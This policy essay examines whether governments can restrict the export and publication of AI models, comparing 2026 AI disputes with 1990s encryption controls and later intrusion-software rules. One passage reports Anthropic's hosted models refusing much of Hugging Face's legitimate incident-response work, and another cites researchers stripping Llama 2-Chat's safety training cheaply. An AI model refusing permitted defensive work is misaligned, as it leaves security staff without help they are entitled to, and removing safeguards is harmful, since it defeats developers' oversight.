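# Can governments ban or restrict the export and distribution of AI models?

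## What a restriction would cover and who has a say

An export control is a rule that requires government permission to send an item, or knowledge of it, to foreign countries or persons. Governments first wrote such rules for weapons and later extended them to commercial goods with military uses. In the 1990s the United States applied them to encryption software. AI models are a recent candidate for such controls. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, to take two of its newest models offline everywhere, and a dispute over freely downloadable Chinese models followed in July. Much in these disputes depends on what people receive when they gain access to a model, and whether anyone can take it back.

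### Weights and answers

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The weights are enough to run the model when used with its architecture, the design that determines how the numbers combine. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, and users send it requests over the internet and receive answers, but never the file. Many people loosely call open-weight models "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who publish weights keep back the training data or the full code.

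Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a company hosting a model after launch can monitor use, cap the number of requests, cut off a customer, investigate abuse, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The company loses these controls over any copy that someone downloads. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, remove its refusals and post the altered version for others, without the developer's help or knowledge. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

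A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back once they are open. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the field. Companies that campaign for open weights accept it too. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's open letter of July 24 against restrictions, acknowledges that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". License terms do little to control how a model is used after release. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were put to military use in China although Meta's terms prohibited it.

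Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and adapt. Many people will presumably use these models through somebody else's servers. A government that cannot recall a published model file can still put pressure on large hosts and download sites, which would make the model harder to get but not unavailable.

### Where a government can act

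The earliest point at which a government can impose controls is training, when it can restrict hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges" and that control should move to chips, which inspectors can trace. A government can also base legal obligations on the amount of computing a training run uses.

Publication is the last moment at which a rule can catch the weights themselves. A government can demand tests, a filing or a license before the developer posts them. Pre-release review of this sort already exists for public services in China, where providers must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. By the end of 2025 more than 700 large models had completed the filing, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*

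When a model is hosted, the state can identify the company running it and send that company an order, which may cover everyone or only foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls on civilian and dual-use items, addressed foreign access to computing power in November 2026. BIS (2026) said its new rule was meant to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip controls. The rule still works through hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

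A government can forbid its own companies and citizens to import or use a model, and it can decline to buy one itself. Declining to buy can be severe for a company with many public-sector customers, even though it seems the mildest of these powers. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The digital civil-liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) describes the resulting "supply chain risk" label as an effective ban on business with agencies and government contractors. A court then suspended it by preliminary injunction.

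### Four measures that people confuse

Public argument tends to run together four measures that bind different people.

| Measure | What it forbids | Who must obey | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban | Sending weights, or the knowledge behind them, to foreign countries or persons without a license | Domestic developers and anyone else who holds the item | Sale and use at home by citizens and permanent residents |
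| Ban on publication | Posting weights where anyone can download them | Developers within the country | Hosted service, at home and abroad |
| Ban on foreign models | Importing or using models from abroad, or from named countries | Domestic companies and users | The foreign developer, and users everywhere else |
| Limit on access to hosted models | Answering requests from certain people | The host | Everyone outside the excluded group |

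In practice, a restriction on exports can also restrict distribution at home. Anyone can use a public download page, so a developer who must keep weights from foreigners has to check every downloader's identity. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that export controls on open models would for this reason destroy "the core of open access". An export ban on an open-weight model therefore amounts to a ban on publication. Something similar happened to the hosted models in June 2026. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut out Americans as well.

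Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a July 2026 company statement that banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would not affect attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He argued that it also would not affect a hostile government that trains models in secret for its own army.

### How US export controls work

Congress authorized export controls on "dual-use" items in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These are civilian goods and technologies that also have military, terrorist or police uses. BIS implements the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the State Department licenses weapons exports under a separate law, and the Treasury runs economic sanctions under a third.

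A company first asks whether its item falls under the EAR. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes from the regulations any unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and it lists posting on a public website as one way to qualify. Weights on an open download page appear to fit, although license terms that limit redistribution might weaken the claim. However, the exclusion is only a regulation, and it already has exceptions for some encryption software and for ready-to-use files that make gun parts.

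No entry on the Commerce Control List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains, covers the weights of general AI models. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have added one, but BIS withdrew it in May 2025. BIS can still require a license to export an unlisted item because of who is buying it or how it will be used. Its Entity List names foreign organizations to which exports need a license.

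Shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States is an export. So is a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If a California laboratory shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats that as an export to India. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule. The rule also does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

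If an export requires a license, the exporter applies to BIS, which may judge the application on its merits or start from a presumption of denial.

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company without issuing a public rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter, which can cover items that were not previously controlled. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that chip companies received such letters in 2022, before that October's public rule on exports to China, and quoted a lawyer who objected that the letters do not treat all companies equally. A recipient that goes ahead without a license violates the EAR, as the law firm Venable (2024) warned its clients.

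These steps suit a developer that sends its weights abroad, but not a hosted model, whose weights never move. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS has traditionally understood "release" as the transfer of something that reveals the technology, chiefly source code, and has classed cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members saw a gap. He also thinks the government might get around this difficulty by treating a model's answer as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build a controlled item.

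Other statutes are no better suited to restricting model exports. The Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the sanctions law exempts "informational materials". An executive order on foreign information technology was written for imports, so it suits a ban on foreign models better than an export ban.

US export law does not cover published weights and may not cover hosted access, so it applies most clearly to weights that a company keeps secret and does not intend to send anywhere. Even there, it would mostly affect the company's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading US laboratories are foreign-born and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would exclude most of the engineers. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, to whom the rule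 does not apply.

### Who gains and who loses

Developers of closed models, who sell access but keep the weights private, would gain from a ban on publication or on Chinese models, because either would remove cheap competitors. They would lose foreign customers and staff under export and access limits. Anthropic was the only frontier developer (a maker of the most capable models at the time) that declined to sign the July letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and critics accused it of wanting to protect its business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei rejected the charge. He did acknowledge in his own statement that a ban on use would shield US AI companies from competition. Google and OpenAI have much the same business to protect, yet both signed, so commercial interest alone evidently does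 not determine a company's position.

Amodei instead asked for tighter chip controls, mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Chip controls would move much of the cost to Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, whose chief executive led the July letter.

Developers of open models have the most direct stake because they reach their users by publishing their models. They include Meta, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how open-model companies earn money from hosting, custom adaptation and software agents built on the free model. Chip and cloud companies make money whichever model a customer runs, and Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave were among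 the more than 200 signatories. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power, so it has a financial interest on both sides. Startups want to build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task.

Civil-liberties groups object to restrictions on principle. EFF fought the encryption controls of the 1990s, arguing that code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and it calls export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse". It is less clear whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026) leaves that question open in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, but would build speech protections into any licensing regime regardless.

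Security researchers need capable models to find flaws before attackers do, and the safeguards on hosted models can hinder this work. Brookings recounts how Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026. Anthropic's hosted models refused much of the work, so Hugging Face's staff turned to a version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped them reconstruct the attack. The episode is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open weights. It doesn't show whether defenders gain more than attackers do, and Amodei doubts that they do in biology, where a capable model might speed up making a virus while a vaccine campaign would still take years.

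Intelligence and military agencies have reasons both to support and to oppose restrictions. They want to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries, and the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment described other powers' progress in AI as a challenge to American advantages. But they also buy from the industry they would restrict. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* raises the question of where regulating the commercial market could affect defense production. Palantir, a large defense contractor, signed the July letter.

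Allied governments have no vote on US restrictions, but they can buy models elsewhere. The think tank CNAS (2026) observed in February, before the June order, that many countries were already hedging against a loss of access. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects them to combine assured access to foreign models with a domestic or open-source fallback. After the order, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", though this does not show that customers switched. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. But a government planning its own supply has to consider what Washington can do as well as what it intended.

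### Political feasibility

With so many parties able to obstruct a measure, its merits on paper say little about its prospects. Political feasibility here means the chance that a government adopts a measure, that the measure survives lobbying and the courts, and that it stays in force long enough to have an effect. Five questions help to judge it in any particular case:

1. Who wanted the restriction?
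2. Who opposed it, and with what means?
3. What law did it rest on?
4. What substitutes could people turn to?
5. How long did it hold?

Cremean finds that US courts tend to uphold agencies' decisions on exports, so an opponent may do better to argue that the law does not cover the activity, or that it violates free speech, than to dispute the danger. For emerging technologies, Congress told the agencies to weigh development abroad, a control's effect on development at home, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread. Cremean thinks many controls on AI software would fail that test. How long a restriction must last depends on its purpose. A few weeks may be enough to get a security flaw repaired, while denying a rival state a capability would take years.

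## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s, few people outside governments and armies worked on it. Then the US government adopted a public cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), for its own sensitive but unclassified data, and academics devised public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. The many papers, books and conferences that followed worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and wants to be able to read them.

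The NSA first tried to restrain research. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, recount that the agency hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication. The committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for an opinion. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee also warned an engineers' society that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. The researchers gave the talk after consulting the university's lawyers. No one in government seriously tried to outlaw the use of encryption inside the United States, which left export controls as the remaining way to restrict it.

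### Encryption as a munition

The State Department kept most encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, and relied on the NSA for advice. An exporter needed a license that named the product and the customer. The National Research Council compared these rules with the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods. State could take as long as it needed, refuse a license on broad grounds of national interest and ignore whether foreign competitors sold the same product. Courts could not review its decisions. Commerce had to decide within 120 days, needed specific grounds to refuse and had to consider foreign supply, so software companies wanted their products on its list.

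The State Department made some exceptions. Banks could buy strong encryption for financial transactions, and products that only checked a user's identity moved to the Commerce Department's list. US companies could usually get licenses to equip their own foreign subsidiaries.

After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council's committee concluded that the controls had two purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access in the long run. The second was to monitor the industry, since companies had to show the government any product they wanted to export. Most companies negotiated with the NSA before applying, and the government could refuse for classified reasons it never disclosed.

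The controls also weakened encryption within the United States, where no law restricted it. Diffie and Landau explain that the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and found it expensive to build and support two versions of a product, so many companies sold everyone the version they could export. Netscape offered Americans a boxed browser with strong encryption, but far more of them used the free download, which had weak encryption because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with 40-bit keys. The FBI, which wanted to preserve its wiretaps, told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed" sales of encryption products in the United States.

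### Key length and the cost of breaking a message

In 1992 RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, reached an agreement with the NSA and the Commerce Department. Companies could export mass-market software after a quick approval if it used one of two RSA ciphers with keys no longer than 40 bits. A National Research Council committee looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit limit, found none, and concluded that the limit was probably a political compromise.

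A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If the cipher has no hidden shortcut, an attacker has to try keys until one works, which takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts on average. Each extra bit doubles that number. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) estimated that about $10,000 would buy an attacker 25 off-the-shelf programmable chips, each able to test 30 million keys a second, or 750 million a second together. A 40-bit key takes about 550 billion (2³⁹) attempts on average, which these chips could make in roughly 12 minutes.

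The table repeats the calculation for longer keys and adds a $300 million machine built from custom chips, which Blaze and colleagues thought an intelligence agency could afford. The times for 40 and 56 bits are theirs, and the 128-bit times are calculated by extending the same arithmetic.

| Key length | Average number of attempts | $10,000 machine | $300 million machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 12 minutes | 0.0002 seconds |
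| 56 bits (DES) | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 18 months | 12 seconds |
| 128 bits | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 7 × 10²¹ years | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ years |

Faster computers would not have changed the last row much. If computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, as Blaze and colleagues assumed, it would take 72 doublings, or 108 years, for a 128-bit key to become as easy to break as a 56-bit key was in 1995.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group that opposed the controls, supported the meeting that produced these estimates, but actual attacks confirmed that 40-bit keys were weak. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's browser in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with a single $83,000 computer.

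Blaze and colleagues also observed that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. Weak encryption therefore saved almost no money, and customers had no reason to accept it except the export rules. Yet allowing even 40-bit keys was a concession by the NSA. As Diffie and Landau explain, interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it can't do this if it can't read them. Even weak encryption on a few percent of the world's traffic would have seriously hampered collection.

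### PGP and the printed source code

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an e-mail encryption program whose keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies spread over the internet, and a federal grand jury in San Jose investigated whether he had broken the export laws. Prosecutors dropped the case in early 1996 without giving a reason.

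Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book. The book used a typeface that scanners could read easily, so a buyer abroad could scan the pages and compile a working program. The government did not challenge the implied claim that the First Amendment protects a book even if a computer can read it. Diffie and Landau suspect that this is why the Zimmermann case ended, which is plausible, though nobody involved has confirmed it.

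Officials had to defend treating encryption code on paper differently from the same code on disk. When Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, asked in 1997 about a textbook that contained encryption code, they replied that he could export the first chapter in print but would need a license to export the same code in electronic form. Their guidance on websites was also unclear. In 1994 the State Department suggested in a letter that someone could post encryption software on a US server if the directory's name changed every few minutes and a notice reserved the software for Americans and Canadians.

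### Clipper and key escrow

In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different solution, the Clipper chip. It used a stronger cipher than DES, with an 80-bit key, but federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into two parts. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts and read the messages.

The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary federal standard in 1994, but few people bought it. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, demonstrated weaknesses in the system. *It Came From Planet Clipper* describes the further risk that US companies would lose sales wherever foreign customers could buy a local product without a built-in wiretap. The FBI had more success with telephone networks, as Congress passed a law in 1994 that let the government require phone companies to build in wiretapping capabilities.

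Clipper changed how officials defended the controls. Most US interception targets foreign countries, many of them friendly, and officials did not want to discuss that in public. According to Diffie and Landau, officials talked instead about terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles. That argument led to proposals that suited the police, such as access to one suspect's keys under a court order. Those proposals did little for the NSA, which wanted to collect foreign traffic in bulk without anyone noticing.

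### The move to Commerce in 1996

In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. On December 30 the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) published the terms in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).

The new rule allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years, until the end of 1998, but only if they committed to "key recovery". This was a new name for a similar idea, in which products let officials read a message without the user's cooperation or knowledge. A company had to submit a business plan for developing or marketing such products, and it kept its export permission only if it met the plan's milestones every six months. Officials still decided case by case whether to allow exports of products with longer keys and no key recovery.

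Moving encryption to the Commerce list brought companies fewer benefits than they had hoped for. The Export Administration Regulations did not cover published software, but the bureau made encryption software an exception. Clinton also ruled out foreign availability as an argument for allowing exports, declaring that they could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. The Justice Department gained a role in reviewing applications, and State Department staff moved to Commerce to run the new system.

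Almost nobody outside government liked the bargain, according to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997). "We're going to be exporting jobs, not cryptography," said D. James Bidzos, the president of RSA Data Security. The government abandoned the bargain before the two years were up. In September 1998 it relaxed the rules for products with keys up to 56 bits, but by then customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys.

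### The evidence at the time

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for an independent study. The council's committee of sixteen included many former officials, and thirteen members received security clearances. Opponents of the controls expected the committee to support the administration. In the summer of 1996 it instead concluded that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages, and it recommended that companies be able to export products containing DES with little difficulty.

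The committee was more careful about whether the controls worked. Critics relied on a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. At an earlier briefing, the company had put the number from foreign countries at 450. These counts proved that knowledge of cryptography had spread, but they were little help in judging whether a foreign customer could find a good replacement for an American product. The company had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it had identified. The committee read the brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious faults. A British product accepted one-character keys, and an Israeli one let the user set the minimum key length to zero. The committee added that comparable American products were not necessarily better.

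Most of these were separate security programs. Customers mainly wanted encryption built into a word processor, browser or operating system, and American companies dominated the market for those products. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software that included encryption. The committee concluded that export controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, although they could not stop major powers, which designed their own. It also warned against attributing too much to the controls, since few people in the United States used encryption either.

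Estimates of lost sales were much weaker. Critics spoke of billions of dollars, and Government Executive reported that US computer companies earned 50 to 60 percent of their revenue from exports. But the National Research Council found plausible arguments for market sizes ranging from several hundred million dollars a year, counting only security products, to the value of all hardware and software that might include encryption. Even a precise figure for the market would not have measured how many customers the controls drove away.

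The committee had better evidence of harm from delay and uncertainty. One US company waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had called the approval a formality. Intruders broke into a multinational company's support office in China and apparently copied its files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had hampered its use there because the site had a Chinese owner.

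### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code took up less than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to protest rules that controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output. Snuffle built encryption out of a hash function. The State Department told Bernstein that the program was a munition and that publishing the code, a paper about it or instructions in English would each require a license. It later dropped its objection to the paper. Bernstein sued, with EFF's support.

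Bernstein won in the district court and then, by two votes to one, in the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. The majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a license before publication was therefore a "prior restraint" on speech, which US courts rarely allow. The court rejected this one because officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific criteria. Officials could also refer an application to the president, after which it could wait indefinitely, and an applicant who was refused a license could not go to court.

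The majority called its holding narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the form in which companies sell most programs. It left open whether the government could require licenses under a system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and judicial review. The government had not tried to prove that publishing Snuffle would cause direct and immediate harm to national security. Such proof might have justified even a prior restraint. In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson argued that most people want encryption code for what it does and that exporting it is more like conduct than speech.

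The decision has little force as precedent. The court withdrew the opinion on September 30, 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records that Bernstein amended the complaint in 2002 to argue that the new rules were still a prior restraint.

Junger wanted to post encryption code on a course website, but lost in the district court, which found code more functional than expressive. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code, a ruling that still stands. They also said that national security can outweigh that protection, but that the government would have to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it "in a direct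 and material way". The judges did not apply this test to the export rules. They sent the case back so that the lower court could consider the new regulations, which had appeared three months earlier. No appeals court issued a final ruling striking down the encryption controls.

### Congress and the January 2000 rule

Members of Congress began introducing bills to loosen the controls in 1996. Later versions were called SAFE, for Security and Freedom through Encryption. President Clinton promised a veto, and Diffie and Landau note that no version came close to having the votes to override one. But support grew, and in 1999 a SAFE bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it and was headed for a vote by the full House. On September 16, Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, announced that the administration would make similar changes itself, which would let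 it avoid a statute that limited its discretion.

The change took effect on January 14, 2000, with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Key length no longer decided whether a company could export a product, though the government kept several controls:

- **Review.** A company had to submit most products for a one-time technical review. It could ship to non-government customers 30 days after filing a complete request unless the bureau told it otherwise.
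- **Government customers.** Companies could sell widely available "retail" products to anyone, including foreign governments. Other products still required a license if the buyer was a government.
- **Notification.** Anyone who published open-source encryption code had to e-mail the bureau its web address or a copy. The code needed no review, and the bureau did not treat public posting as knowingly exporting to a forbidden country.
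- **Embargoes.** The restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria stayed in place.

Products that protected large communications networks did not count as retail. Diffie and Landau point out that these networks are the main target of US interception, and call the rule a clever compromise between business and intelligence interests.

In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of encryption controls among its members and close trading partners. The United States followed in October 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* dropped the 30-day wait and the special treatment of government buyers for the EU and eight other countries. A few weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and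 he dropped the matter.

### Why the government gave way

Diffie and Landau name the internet as the most conspicuous cause of the relaxation of export controls, and the order of events supports them. In 1992 few people bought encryption, so a 40-bit limit on keys mainly affected a few software companies. Online commerce then created demand for encryption in ordinary browsers and servers, and weak keys became a problem for banks, shops and their customers, in the United States as much as abroad. The government also had its own reason to relax the controls. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies would not build strong security into their products if that meant they could not export them.

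Lobbying turned this demand into votes in Congress. The companies and trade groups that commented on the 2000 rule included IBM, Microsoft, Sun, Hewlett-Packard and Citigroup. In the Bernstein case, the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch joined a brief with the National Association of Manufacturers and a conservative foundation. Pressure from Congress and the need for Silicon Valley's support in the coming election both explain the timing of Gore's announcement well. But Clinton could have vetoed the SAFE bill, and Congress would probably have failed to override him, so Congress alone did not force the change.

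The courts had a narrower effect. The Ninth Circuit ruled four months before Gore's announcement, and the new rule treated published source code more leniently than almost anything else. Diffie and Landau write that the government feared the Supreme Court would strike down controls on source code. That fear would explain the concession on source code, but not why the government also freed commercial products, which companies mostly sold as object code.

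Foreign supply mattered more at the end of the decade than at the beginning. In 1996 American companies still had few foreign rivals for software with built-in encryption. Two years later the administration persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, to exempt mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits, which implied that members would control anything stronger. If they had done so, foreign competition might have stayed weak. Then Europeans learned more about ECHELON, a US-led interception network, and many suspected that it was used for commercial spying. Their governments wanted strong encryption as protection against the United States. The spread of open-source software made the controls even harder to enforce, because foreign programmers could add encryption to an American operating system exported without it.

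The hardest explanation to judge is that intelligence agencies gave way because they had found other ways to gather intelligence. Diffie and Landau say that the agencies became less vocal once the debate had turned to the needs of the police. They also write that studying who contacts whom appears to be more useful against terrorists than listening in. The 2000 rule gave the agencies an early look at new products and a say over sales to foreign governments. Together, these points suggest that the NSA could accept the outcome, but there is no direct evidence of what it could do by 1999. Electronic commerce remains the best explanation, since without it industry and Congress would have had much less reason to press the government to relax the controls.

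Diffie and Landau, who opposed the export controls, judge that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. If the aim was delay, as intelligence officials told the National Research Council, the policy largely succeeded, but it also left Americans with weaker security.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Open-Weight Paradox* compares model weights to encryption, and the comparison holds in some respects. The National Research Council warned that a single copy of a program taken abroad could be used to make unlimited perfect copies, which is also true of a weights file. The side effects at home are similar too. Netscape's weakened download and Anthropic's shutdown of June 2026 both affected Americans because neither company could separate them from foreigners.

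Some of this history supports the case for controls. In 1996 the government changed a regulation, without a new law, to remove encryption from the exclusion for published software, and it could try to do the same with open weights. However, it would be acting under a different statute. Clinton declared that the availability of encryption abroad was irrelevant to controlling its export, but agencies must now consider the development of emerging technologies abroad. The outcome of a court challenge would also be less predictable. Bernstein and Junger won because programmers read source code. Nobody reads weights that way, so whether weights are speech is a separate dispute.

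The largest difference between PGP and a frontier AI model is the cost of making it. Zimmermann wrote PGP without a company behind him, and any competent programmer abroad could have built something similar from published mathematics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Few organizations can spend that much, and they also need advanced chips that are already under US export controls. A ban on exporting a frontier model might therefore deny it to others for longer than the encryption rules could have denied them PGP. But this advantage disappears once a developer in any country publishes the weights of a comparable model. Even then, hardware remains an obstacle to running the model, whereas strong encryption ran on an ordinary personal computer.

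Unlike AI models, encryption was seldom practical to offer as a hosted service, because a user who sent a readable message to a distant server would expose it on the way. Users needed their own copies of the program, so with PGP the government had no host that it could order to cut off access.

Delay may also be worth more for AI than it was for encryption. Once 128-bit encryption had spread, export controls had little left to protect, because no foreseeable computer could break it by trying keys and users needed nothing stronger. AI models keep improving, so a government that holds back the newest one for a year may gain something even if last year's models are widely available for download.

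Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. The National Research Council weighed that benefit against the intelligence and evidence the government would lose, and concluded that wider use of encryption does more good than harm. That conclusion does not automatically apply to AI models, because a capable model can help people attack others' computers as well as defend their own.

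## Later controls on intrusion software and gun design files

In 2013 governments began trying to control two more kinds of digital files: software for breaking into computers, and files that a 3D printer can use to make a working gun.

### The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software

The Arab Spring uprisings exposed how repressive governments used Western companies' software to spy on dissidents. According to Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, human rights organizations sued a French company that had supplied Libya, and the British campaign group Privacy International pressed its government to use its export laws. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export-control group that had dealt with encryption in 1998, to add two kinds of surveillance product to its control list. These were tools built around "intrusion software" and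 systems that monitor internet traffic across a network. The group then had 41 members, including Russia. All members must agree to any change in the list, and each applies it through its own national rules.

The negotiators defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeats a computer's protective features. It must also take or alter data, or divert a program from its normal course so that it follows outside instructions. The controls applied to products that create, deliver and command intrusion software, such as the package that the company Hacking Team sold to police and intelligence agencies, and to the know-how for developing it, but not to the software itself.

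Security researchers routinely write programs that fit this definition. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher usually uses it to make the affected software do something its developers never intended, such as opening the Windows calculator.

### A bug report under the 2015 draft

In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft of the US rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. It proposed a license requirement for every destination except Canada and removed nearly all the usual exceptions, including one for mass-market software. The controlled know-how included "proprietary research" on computer vulnerabilities. By default, BIS would refuse a license for anything with "zero-day" or "rootkit" capabilities. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed and usually does not know about. A rootkit hides an intruder's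 presence. BIS planned to issue broad licenses to some exporters and to look favorably on sales to US subsidiaries and to business partners in friendly countries. It admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have.

Suppose that a researcher in Boston finds that an overlong password crashes a router made in Germany, and wants to tell the manufacturer. BIS tried to explain such cases in a list of questions and answers, which Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, quoted and criticized in comments to the bureau. Under those answers, the license requirement would have depended on what the researcher sent:

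1. A description of the flaw and its cause would not need a license.
2. A sample exploit, meaning a short program that uses the flaw to take over the router, would not need one either, because the draft did not control intrusion software itself.
3. An explanation of how to make the exploit work reliably despite the router's defenses would need a license, because it is information "required for" developing intrusion software.

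The manufacturer needs the explanation most. Bratus pointed out that companies give low priority to flaws their existing defenses already block, so a report is most valuable when it shows that an attack still gets through. The application might also have faced the presumption of denial, because the flaw was still unfixed. The researcher could have avoided the license by publishing everything, because published information falls outside the EAR, but that would have told attackers about the flaw before the manufacturer could repair it. Discussing the exploit with a doctoral student from India in the same laboratory could also have required a license, as a deemed export.

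Google expected to need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands, because its engineers discuss vulnerabilities across many countries in e-mails, bug-tracking systems and instant messages, any of which the rule might cover (Martin and Willis 2015). Bratus listed defensive products that the rule would also have covered. Antivirus companies run captured malware in sealed environments, called sandboxes, which must communicate with intrusion software to study it. Training courses and hacking competitions have students attack deliberately weak programs. According to BIS, however, the draft did not cover know-how for malware that only damages or destroys systems.

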